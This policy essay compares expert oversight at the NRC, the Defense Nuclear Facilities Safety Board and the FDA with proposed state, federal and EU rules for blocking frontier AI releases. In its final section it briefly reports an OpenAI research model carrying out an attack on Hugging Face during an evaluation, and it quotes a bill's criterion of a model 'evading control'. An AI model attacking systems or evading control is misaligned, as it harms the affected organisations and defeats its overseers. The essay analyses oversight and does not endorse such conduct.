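The AEC could fairly say that, as it had predicted, research answered the committee's main question before the reactor ran. But the committee had written only that the evidence was missing in 1956, which was true. The AEC's worst mistake was to hide the disagreement. Without Murray, people living near the site might not have known there was anything to challenge.

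Since 1957 the committee's advice has sometimes led to design changes, even though it has no power to block a design. In 2020 it pointed out that during some accidents in a small reactor designed by NuScale, water containing too little boron could collect and then flow back into the core. Boron absorbs neutrons, so the diluted water could restart the chain reaction. NuScale modified the design before the NRC approved it.

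### The reforms of 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to remake the NRC. The order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on building and operating new reactors. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the administration wanted to support the nuclear industry and reduce dependence on foreign technology, and it told the NRC to balance safety against the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security. If the NRC misses a deadline, it loses some of its fees, but the reactor does not get automatic approval.

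Supporters think slow reviews also do harm. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have gone into commercial operation. Those two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, took nearly four years to license. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argued that fast-growing electricity demand requires quicker decisions (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). A utility that can't get a reactor may burn more coal or gas, and nobody will trace the resulting air pollution deaths to a late licence.

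This is a serious argument, but Vogtle is a poor example of it. The builders received their licence in 2012 and the first of the two reactors entered service in 2023, so construction took far longer than the review.

The NRC's recent speed is better evidence for the reforms. In September 2026 it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months. It had once estimated 36 months for the same licence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article sympathetic to the reforms. Canada's regulator had licensed the same design in 2025, which probably made the NRC's review faster. The speed of the approval also doesn't show whether the reviewers missed anything.

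Critics worry about who does the reviewing and how free they are to object. House Democrats cited reports that an official connected with the Department of Government Efficiency had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactor projects from the Energy and Defense departments. They also alleged that department staff had forced out senior NRC employees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

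The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Freedom Bunker notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC itself had let only four people go. Nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned. These figures rule out mass dismissals but don't explain why people chose to leave. Most of the people GAO interviewed weren't worried about safety or delays. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether faster procedures had made up for the lost staff.

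The NRC is changing its safety requirements as well as its timetable. In July 2026 it proposed to stop requiring reactor operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and to use fixed thresholds instead. How much radiation is acceptable is partly a value judgement, so an elected president has a better claim than engineers to influence it. Critics have a stronger case about the process. According to a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the NRC was revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. In the letter, the NRC was asked to justify each important change, explain the advisory committee's role and hand over staff members' formal written disagreements.

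The advisory committee still has its legal duty, but its role has shrunk. The White House order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, cuts the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires and limits its reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page says "unique, novel and noteworthy", which would be narrower if read literally, because an issue would have to be all three.

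Having the country's best reactor experts study the tenth copy of a familiar design achieves little. But if they review only what is noteworthy, somebody has to decide in advance what qualifies, and a dangerous part may not look noteworthy. Under this rule, the committee would obviously have examined a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, but it might have skipped the reactor's zirconium plates.

### A board that can demand an answer

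When Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, it considered giving the Board a regulator's powers. Many officials feared that a regulator could hold up weapons production in the name of safety, which they described as "unilateral disarmament". Congress settled for five experts who could investigate, hold hearings and make recommendations. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history the Library of Congress prepared for the Board, describes this compromise.

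The Secretary of Energy can reject a recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but can't lawfully ignore it. After the Board publishes a recommendation, the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. If the Secretary accepts, the department must send the Board a plan within another 90 days and finish the work within a year, or explain the delay to Congress. The Department of Energy's annual report on the Board (2026) sets out these steps.

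Successive secretaries accepted every formal recommendation for the first 20 years, but a board that knows the Secretary can refuse may recommend only what it expects the department to accept.

The department first rejected a recommendation outright in September 2019, according to Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group. The Board had wanted better protection against an accident at a plant in South Carolina that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. According to *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020), the Board suspected that the department had refused because most of the people at risk were department employees and contractors, whom the department may not have thought the Board was entitled to protect. But in 2023 the Board required the department to report every year on safety improvements at the plant, and the department did so in 2025.

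The department has responded more favorably, at least formally, to the Board's other three recommendations since 2019. It accepted one on hazards at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, and the Board closed it nearly six years after issuing it. The department accepted part of a second, on nuclear safety rules, and the Board revised and reaffirmed it, according to the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021). The third, from January 2024, was about moving radioactive material around a site. Parts of the work on both the safety rules and transport have since stopped while the department rewrites its standards to comply with executive orders. Acceptance therefore overstates the Board's influence, because the department can accept a recommendation and then take years to act on it.

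### What happens when the department stops answering

The Board has had two disputes over access to information, and they ended very differently. In May 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the Board's access to contractors. The Board questioned department officials at a public hearing and was not reassured, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. Congress changed the law to protect the Board's access, and the department replaced the order in 2020.

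The second dispute began after the Board had lost most of its members. It needs three of its five members to hold a formal vote, and it fell below that number in January 2025. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that by late October only Patricia Lee was left, and the President had nominated nobody since returning to office. By law, the Board loses some powers after a year without a quorum. It could no longer issue formal recommendations or hold hearings and could give only ordinary advice, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

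A rule meant to repair the Board has contributed to its shortage of members. In 2018 outside assessors found that the members were so divided that staff morale had collapsed. Congress then stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, partly to remove those who wouldn't cooperate. Nominating and confirming a replacement can take more than a year, so a seat can stay empty long after a member's term ends.

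In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that the Department of Energy had not denied it any information in the previous six months (DNFSB, 2025). On 10 March 2026 two senior department officials told managers at the weapons sites to refer doubtful requests from the Board to headquarters before answering. In their memorandum, they argued that the Board had no right to see draft standards or internal deliberations, and that the safety of the weapons themselves was outside its remit. The Board replied in a letter to the Secretary (DNFSB, 2026).

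The department has a reasonable interest in letting its officials discuss unfinished ideas privately, but the Board has the better legal argument. The law gives the Board whatever access it "considers necessary", including to information about weapons. It also forbids the Board to publish deliberative information, which implies that Congress expected the Board to see some.

By July the DNFSB (2026) had counted eight explicit refusals in six months and called its difficulties the most significant in its history. It could not complete a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be dangerous. The department also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from its own nuclear safety requirements because it considered the reviews internal documents, so the Board could not check why the department had exempted itself.

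The department emphasised its cooperation. In the year to September 2025 it had given the Board more than 3,000 documents and taken part in 12 meetings or briefings, but most of the refusals came later. According to the Board, the Secretary did not reply to its April letter, and the department also missed the 2026 report on the tritium plant. In August the department announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others under an initiative called Project Velocity. It said it wanted to hold contractors accountable for results instead of for following procedures. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to find out whether anyone had tested how the changes would affect safety. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that in November the Board still lacked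 full access to the weapons site in Nevada.

The two disputes differed in more than the number of Board members, because Congress and the administration had also changed by 2026. They still show what advice needs to have any effect. It has to be published so that people with more power than the adviser can take up the problem, as Congress did in 1957 and again after the 2018 hearing. The decision-maker has to have a duty to reply, which commits them to reasons that others can check. Publication and a duty to reply are not much use if the adviser lacks access and so doesn't know what to ask about. Somebody also has to keep the adviser's seats filled, preferably not the government whose department it reviews.

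The duty to reply was also weak because the weapons plants could keep running while the Secretary was silent. An AI company could likewise launch a model and answer the reviewer's memo months later. Hastings-Woodhouse would avoid this by making an expert board's decisions binding. A milder remedy would be to hold the launch until the company has replied, so that it gains no time by ignoring the advice.

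## What drug-approval records show about advisory votes

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has made only four formal recommendations since the start of 2019, too few to show how often officials follow expert advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a much larger sample because it asks outside experts to vote publicly on drugs and later announces its own decisions. Researchers can compare the two in hundreds of cases. These cases include drugs that turned out to be harmless, whereas accident investigators rarely hear about objections raised before a safe flight.

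### Who decides whether a drug goes on sale

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company runs the trials and submits the results, and a team of FDA doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists reviews them. The director of the office above that team usually signs the decision, according to *Agency Scientific Dispute* by Unger (2016), who held that job at the time. The head of the FDA's drug centre can take over a decision, and the commissioner, whom the president appoints, can overrule the head of the centre.

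Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, along with members who represent patients, consumers and industry. The committee hears from the company and the FDA's reviewers, then takes a vote that the FDA doesn't have to follow.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings on drugs and medical devices between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22 per cent of cases, and in three-quarters of these it was stricter than its advisers.

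*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, most of which included a vote. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 88 per cent of the votes that could be compared with a decision. It had approved 97 per cent of new drugs with a positive vote, but also a third of those with a negative one. On these figures, the FDA was usually more lenient than its advisers when the two disagreed.

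The two studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they followed votes for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues stopped counting a year after each vote. When Daval and colleagues used the same one-year limit for new drugs, they got nearly the same result.

| Study | Votes compared | When the FDA's action was judged | FDA followed the vote | Direction of disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
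| Zhang and colleagues | 376, drugs and devices | Within a year | 78% | FDA stricter in 75% |
| Daval and colleagues | 215, new drugs | After a year | 86% | FDA stricter in 22 of 30 |
| Daval and colleagues | 207, new drugs | November 2022 | 88% | FDA more lenient in 20 of 25 |

The FDA later approved nearly all the drugs its advisers had supported, so most of its early refusals of those drugs were delays. The median wait for approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. By then the company might have had new evidence, in which case the approval would hardly count as overruling the advisers.

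These figures give a rough idea of what would have happened if the committees had held a veto. Within a year of a negative vote, the FDA approved only 8 of 66 new drugs, so a veto would have changed at most eight outcomes in that period. The FDA later approved about a dozen more without asking the committee to vote again. With a veto, the companies would have had to take their new evidence back to the committee, which might well have changed its mind. The FDA held a second vote on six rejected drugs, and the committee supported all six. The FDA probably chose drugs whose evidence had improved, so this success rate would not apply to every rejected drug.

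Two of the cases in which the FDA overruled its advisers look more like the dispute over Tuesday's launch. The advisers voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until there were results from further trials, but the FDA approved both without waiting.

High agreement also doesn't prove that the advisers influenced the FDA. They may have predicted its decision, or the FDA may have arranged the meeting to get the answer it wanted. The FDA writes the questions, decides which drugs go to a committee, and brings in temporary members for particular meetings. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 drug meetings. The FDA followed 85 per cent of those committees' recommendations.

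The FDA could also avoid a negative vote by not asking a committee to vote. According to an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite, more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee first, but only 6 per cent of those approved in 2021 had. A launch team that had to publish its reviewers' votes might likewise stop asking them to vote.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's advice when its members were divided, but found no link between these departures and media coverage or members' conflicts of interest. This is mildly reassuring, because an official learns much less from a 7–6 vote than from a 13–0 vote. Members can have doubts even when the vote is lopsided. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched nearly 15 years of transcripts for cancer experts who said they had struggled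 to choose between yes and no.

### When the FDA's own reviewers disagree

Disputes among the FDA's own staff are closer to those inside an AI company. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reviews the files that the FDA published on 174 drugs it approved between 2011 and 2015. Staff disagreed about some aspect of 42 of the drugs, including whether to approve 12 of them at all. The FDA attached a follow-up study or a risk-management plan to 11 of those 12 approvals, so the dissenters may have got some of what they wanted.

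The study covers only approved drugs, so it can't show how often reviewers wanted to approve a drug that the FDA refused. It would also miss any disagreement that staff didn't write down.

These studies compared votes or opinions with decisions and did not follow what happened to patients, so they don't show which side was right. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, covers work by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that links rushed approvals, made just before a deadline, to more safety problems later. To judge the overrulings, we have to look at individual drugs.

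### Eteplirsen: a small rise in a missing protein

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and most die between their teens and their thirties. The company Sarepta designed the drug eteplirsen to help about 13 per cent of patients make a shortened form of the protein.

Sarepta applied for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a "surrogate endpoint", a laboratory measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The surrogate was the amount of dystrophin in the boys' muscles. In the best data, from 12 boys treated for 48 weeks, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22 to 0.32 per cent of the normal level.

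Everyone at the FDA accepted that this rise was real, but they disagreed about whether it was big enough to help. Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, saw no evidence that it was big enough. According to BioPharma Dive, he thought boys would need about 10 per cent of the normal level. The review team unanimously opposed approval. In April 2016, before these data arrived, the advisory committee had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the patient and consumer representatives, so the other ten members voted 7–3 against.

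Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, overruled them all. She told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but rarely consider the mistake of refusing one that works. She also argued that Sarepta would run out of money to study its drugs if the FDA said no. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo by the FDA's acting chief scientist, gives this account and reports that Woodcock acknowledged she had been leaning towards approval since 2014.

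Unger appealed, but the appeal board could only consider whether Woodcock had followed the proper process and listened to him, and it found that she had. Borio pointed out that Unger would then have had no formal review of the science at any level, and the board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do so. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Califf deferred to Woodcock, saying he lacked the technical expertise. The FDA approved eteplirsen that September. An AI company could easily set up an appeal with the same flaw, in which a reviewer could show that the company broke its procedure but couldn't get anyone to check the tests.

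Nearly ten years later, Sarepta still described eteplirsen as having accelerated approval, so the confirmation meant to settle the argument had not led to full approval. The FDA had meanwhile granted accelerated approval to two similar Sarepta drugs. In a trial with 225 patients, those two drugs did not statistically significantly improve how fast boys climbed four steps. The difference was 0.06 steps a second, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 31 per cent of the time. Sarepta got a stronger result by leaving out 23 patients whose first measurements fell during the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, but reanalysing a failed trial makes a favourable result easier to find. The FDA is due to decide on full approval for the two drugs by 28 February 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*.

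The failed trial supports Unger's doubts, though it didn't test eteplirsen itself. Woodcock was right about the money in that Sarepta survived and paid for the trial. But Sarepta says the three drugs also brought in $228.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. A company earning that much from an unconfirmed drug has little reason to hurry the trial that might end its sales.

### Aducanumab: approval on a question the advisers had not voted on

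Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two large trials, only one of which seemed to show a benefit. The FDA appeared ready to approve the drug before its advisory committee met in November 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *Will Aducanumab Join List Of Drugs Approved By US FDA*. The committee voted almost unanimously that the positive trial was not enough.

The FDA then changed its grounds for approval. In June 2021 it gave the drug accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not voted on whether clearing amyloid was a good enough surrogate for clinical benefit. Three members resigned after the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later worked with Daval on the study of committee votes. He therefore had a personal stake in the subject, although the study's figures come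 from public records.

Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, decided in 2022 to pay for aducanumab only in trials. *A review of public comments* found that some people who wrote to Medicare thought the approval had damaged the FDA's reputation, while others saw it as a source of hope. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so patients never found out whether it worked. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to another drug that clears amyloid, after a trial in which it modestly slowed patients' decline. That makes the FDA's choice of amyloid as a surrogate look more reasonable, but it doesn't show that the advisers misread Biogen's trials.

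### Elevidys: deaths after an expanded approval

In 2023 the FDA's outside advisers narrowly supported accelerated approval of Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne and a gene therapy, but the agency's own reviewers opposed it. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, approved it for boys aged four and five. A veto for the reviewers would have stopped him, but not one for the advisory committee, which had supported approval.

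A larger trial then missed its main goal, but in June 2024 Marks overruled his reviewers again and extended the approval to most patients aged four or older, including those who could no longer walk. Two of these older patients died of liver failure after treatment, one in March 2025 and one in June. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipments in July, and Sarepta at first refused to stop them all. In November the FDA limited the treatment to patients who can walk and required its strongest safety warning. By spring 2026 Sarepta was testing whether a drug that suppresses the immune system could make the treatment safe enough for patients who cannot.

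The reviewers had mainly doubted that Elevidys worked, so the deaths don't prove that they had foreseen the danger. But even a small risk of death is hard to justify in a treatment with no proven benefit. Marks had extended the approval to the group in which the two patients died, and the FDA could reverse that decision only after they had been treated.

### How strict should approval be?

Woodcock's argument about refusing a good drug needs a better test than eteplirsen. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* followed 302 first applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt and another 71 later, a median of 435 days after the first refusal. Some patients presumably died while waiting for drugs that worked, though some of those delays also led to fixes for problems with doses or safety.

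Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out how strict the FDA should be if it wanted to do the least total harm. It can make two mistakes. Let $c_1$ be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and $c_2$ the harm per patient from rejecting a drug that works. A trial produces a score, and the FDA approves the drug if the score is above a cut-off, $\lambda$. Useless drugs score 0 on average and working drugs score $d$, which is higher in larger trials. If half of all drugs work, then for a trial of a given size the best cut-off is

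$$\lambda = \frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln(c_2/c_1)}{d}$$

The more harm a disease does, the larger $c_2$ is and the lower the cut-off should be. They estimated $c_1$ at 0.07 from the average harm done by medical treatment, on a scale where death counts as 1. For pancreatic cancer, $c_2$ is 0.71. With about 1,000 patients in each group, $d$ is 2.83, and the formula gives a cut-off of about 0.6. A useless drug would then have a 27 or 28 per cent chance of approval, compared with 2.5 per cent under the usual standard. For prostate cancer, where $c_2$ is 0.05, the best chance to allow is about 1.2 per cent, so the usual standard is too lenient. For Alzheimer's, the best chance to allow is about 5 per cent.

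The published version of the analysis, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reached similar figures of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. In practice the FDA used to be stricter than 2.5 per cent, because it typically wanted two successful trials. If each trial has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a useless drug, only one useless drug in 1,600 would pass both. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that one main trial, backed by confirmatory evidence, would normally be enough.

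These results depend on rough assumptions, including that half of all drugs work and that every useless drug does the same amount of harm. They support Woodcock's general point that a fatal disease justifies more risk. They give much less support for approving eteplirsen, because the rise in dystrophin had already passed the statistical test, and the dispute was about whether such a small rise mattered. The model also assumes trials with hundreds or thousands of patients, although it would allow smaller ones for rare diseases.

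For a frontier model, by contrast, approving an unsafe model may do more harm than blocking a safe one. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is 100 times as bad, and that half of all models are safe. If the safety tests were as informative as the pancreatic cancer trial, the best cut-off would let through only about 0.1 per cent of unsafe models but block nearly 60 per cent of safe ones. With better tests, where $d$ is 5, it would let through even fewer unsafe models and block only about 6 per cent of safe ones. An AI company that dislikes strict reviewers therefore has good reason to pay for better tests.

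### Advisory committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA held only seven advisory meetings on drugs in 2025 and went against the committee's vote after three, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Between 2020 and 2024, it had disagreed with 16 per cent of votes. Seven meetings are too few to establish a trend, because even if the true rate were still 16 per cent, the FDA would disagree with at least three of seven votes about 9 per cent of the time.

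The fall in the number of meetings matters more. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he didn't think meetings on individual drugs were needed, though he later seemed to back away from this. No committee met to discuss a drug between July 2025 and the end of April 2026. A senior FDA official defended the change by saying that meetings were slow and costly, that companies carefully selected the public speakers, and that some experts hadn't done the reading (Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought*). These are real problems, but the FDA could fix most of them by choosing better members and making companies disclose whom they paid to speak.

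The meetings resumed with two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. McKenzie reported in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the panel voted 6–3 against one and 7–1 for the other. After the commissioner and the head of the vaccines and gene therapy centre left, their temporary successors scheduled more meetings. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* quoted former officials who welcomed the change but worried about who would be on the panels. The committee on gene therapies had only four permanent members shortly before it was due to consider two drugs that the FDA had already rejected.

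A panel can also be too lenient. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), despite little solid evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called this a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. If a panel like this held a veto, it would matter even more who appointed its members.

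### Where an AI company differs from the FDA

Drug reviewers usually agree in advance on what a trial should measure, such as survival or how fast a patient climbs stairs. The worst disputes came when officials relied instead on a surrogate, an indirect measure of whether the drug helps patients. Most safety tests of AI models also use surrogates. For example, the public needs to know whether a model will help somebody carry out an attack, but nobody can run a trial of that, so testers count refused requests instead. AI reviewers should therefore expect more disputes like the one over eteplirsen.

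The FDA can also correct some of its mistakes. It gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and revoked it in 2011, after a further trial found that it didn't help women live longer. It took 12 years to revoke approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. Both approvals exposed patients to risks for years, but the FDA could stop further sales. A company can't take back model weights that people have downloaded, so it's more important to get the first decision right.

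The biggest difference is that Woodcock and Marks, who overruled the reviewers, worked for a regulator that didn't sell the drugs, and Sarepta needed their approval to sell them. When an AI company's chief executive overrules a reviewer, it is as if Sarepta had approved eteplirsen itself. The FDA's record of following nearly nine votes in ten is therefore poor evidence that AI companies would treat advice equally well. The FDA must also publish its reviews of a new drug within 30 days of approving it, so outsiders can read Unger's objections and Woodcock's reply.

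## Laws and bills that would let outsiders block a model

In early December 2026, no American law required an AI company to get anyone's approval before releasing a frontier model, whereas drug companies need the FDA's approval before a launch. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June by using export controls, which are meant to keep technology away from certain foreign buyers. Three states have laws on frontier models, the European Union has a stronger one, and members of Congress have proposed at least five bills that would let the government stop a model.

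### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

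None of these laws makes a release wait for an official's approval. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office about an early federal draft, describes the leading state laws as rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers. If the company planning Tuesday's launch broke a promise in its framework to test the model without its refusals, California could fine it, but only after the launch. A million-dollar fine is very little to a company that spends billions on computing. To stop the launch, a state's attorney general would have to persuade a judge, as Florida's has been trying to do with OpenAI.

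California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, across the states, the most demanding bills likewise failed and the ones that became law mostly copied what companies were already doing.

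### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's (2024) rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

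A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and the panel can't order anything itself.

The Act does not require approval before release, so the company could launch a model and the Commission would have to build a case afterwards. That may be good enough for a model that people use through a website, because the developer can switch it off, but it is nearly useless once people have downloaded the model's weights.

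### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

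The verifier would examine the company's safety framework, its governance and how the company had handled the risks it found. After receiving the verifier's report, the company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but could not stop the model.

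The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd judgement to ask of a testing organisation. Its staff may know whether a week of refused requests is good evidence, but they would also have to weigh the model's help to hospitals against the chance of an attack. The bill could avoid this by having verifiers report whether the evidence meets a published requirement and having an official weigh the benefits against the risk.

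Verifiers would have reasons to be both strict and lenient. They would lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to make. This gives them an incentive to put objections in writing. But the company chooses and hires the verifier, much as NASA's shuttle programme bought its own safety reviews, and a verifier known for objecting may get fewer clients. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary.

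Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident would have to involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the June draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July text does, so a model that helped with thousands of small frauds would not qualify.

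An order could take effect quickly, but an appeal would be slow. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, possibly until 10 April. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one, which could last up to 90 days and would need a new finding for each renewal. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but no court could review the facts before that stage. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run the hearing on the Secretary's own order, though the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it.

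Letting the Secretary block a model for 45 days without involving a judge is reasonable if the model is about to help someone make a weapon. But if the Secretary is mistaken, the model could be unavailable for more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were in June.

The power would probably not help the reviewer of Tuesday's launch, who has found a gap in the evidence but no impending catastrophe. The burden of proof would be on the Secretary, who would have to show that the model was dangerous.

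The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Each final order needs a written finding and, if the department has published methods for one, a technical assessment. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to explain a decision to do nothing after a verifier's warning, so a Secretary could overrule the experts by ignoring them. By contrast, the Secretary of Energy must answer a recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board within 45 days.

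Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to be a response to the improvised export controls of June, but officials might avoid Section 8 by giving a different reason for a restriction. When the Commerce Department lifted those controls, it mentioned the risk of "diversion" to the wrong people.

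The July text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covered. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. Companies would have had a year to publish their federal frameworks, but the bill set no delay before it overrode state law, so neither could have been in force for months.

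Trahan's revision, announced on 19 November, would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from 3 December, would reverse the burden of proof by requiring companies to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime. The regulator would set up the evaluations, and independent verification organisations would carry them out.

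The SAFE AI Act would instead put government testers inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Celeste Maloy, the draft's one Republican backer, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

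Covering internal use is an improvement, since OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. That attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule requiring tests before use might have come too late. But government evaluators at the company in May might have asked about the strange network traffic.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. They say the draft's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately.

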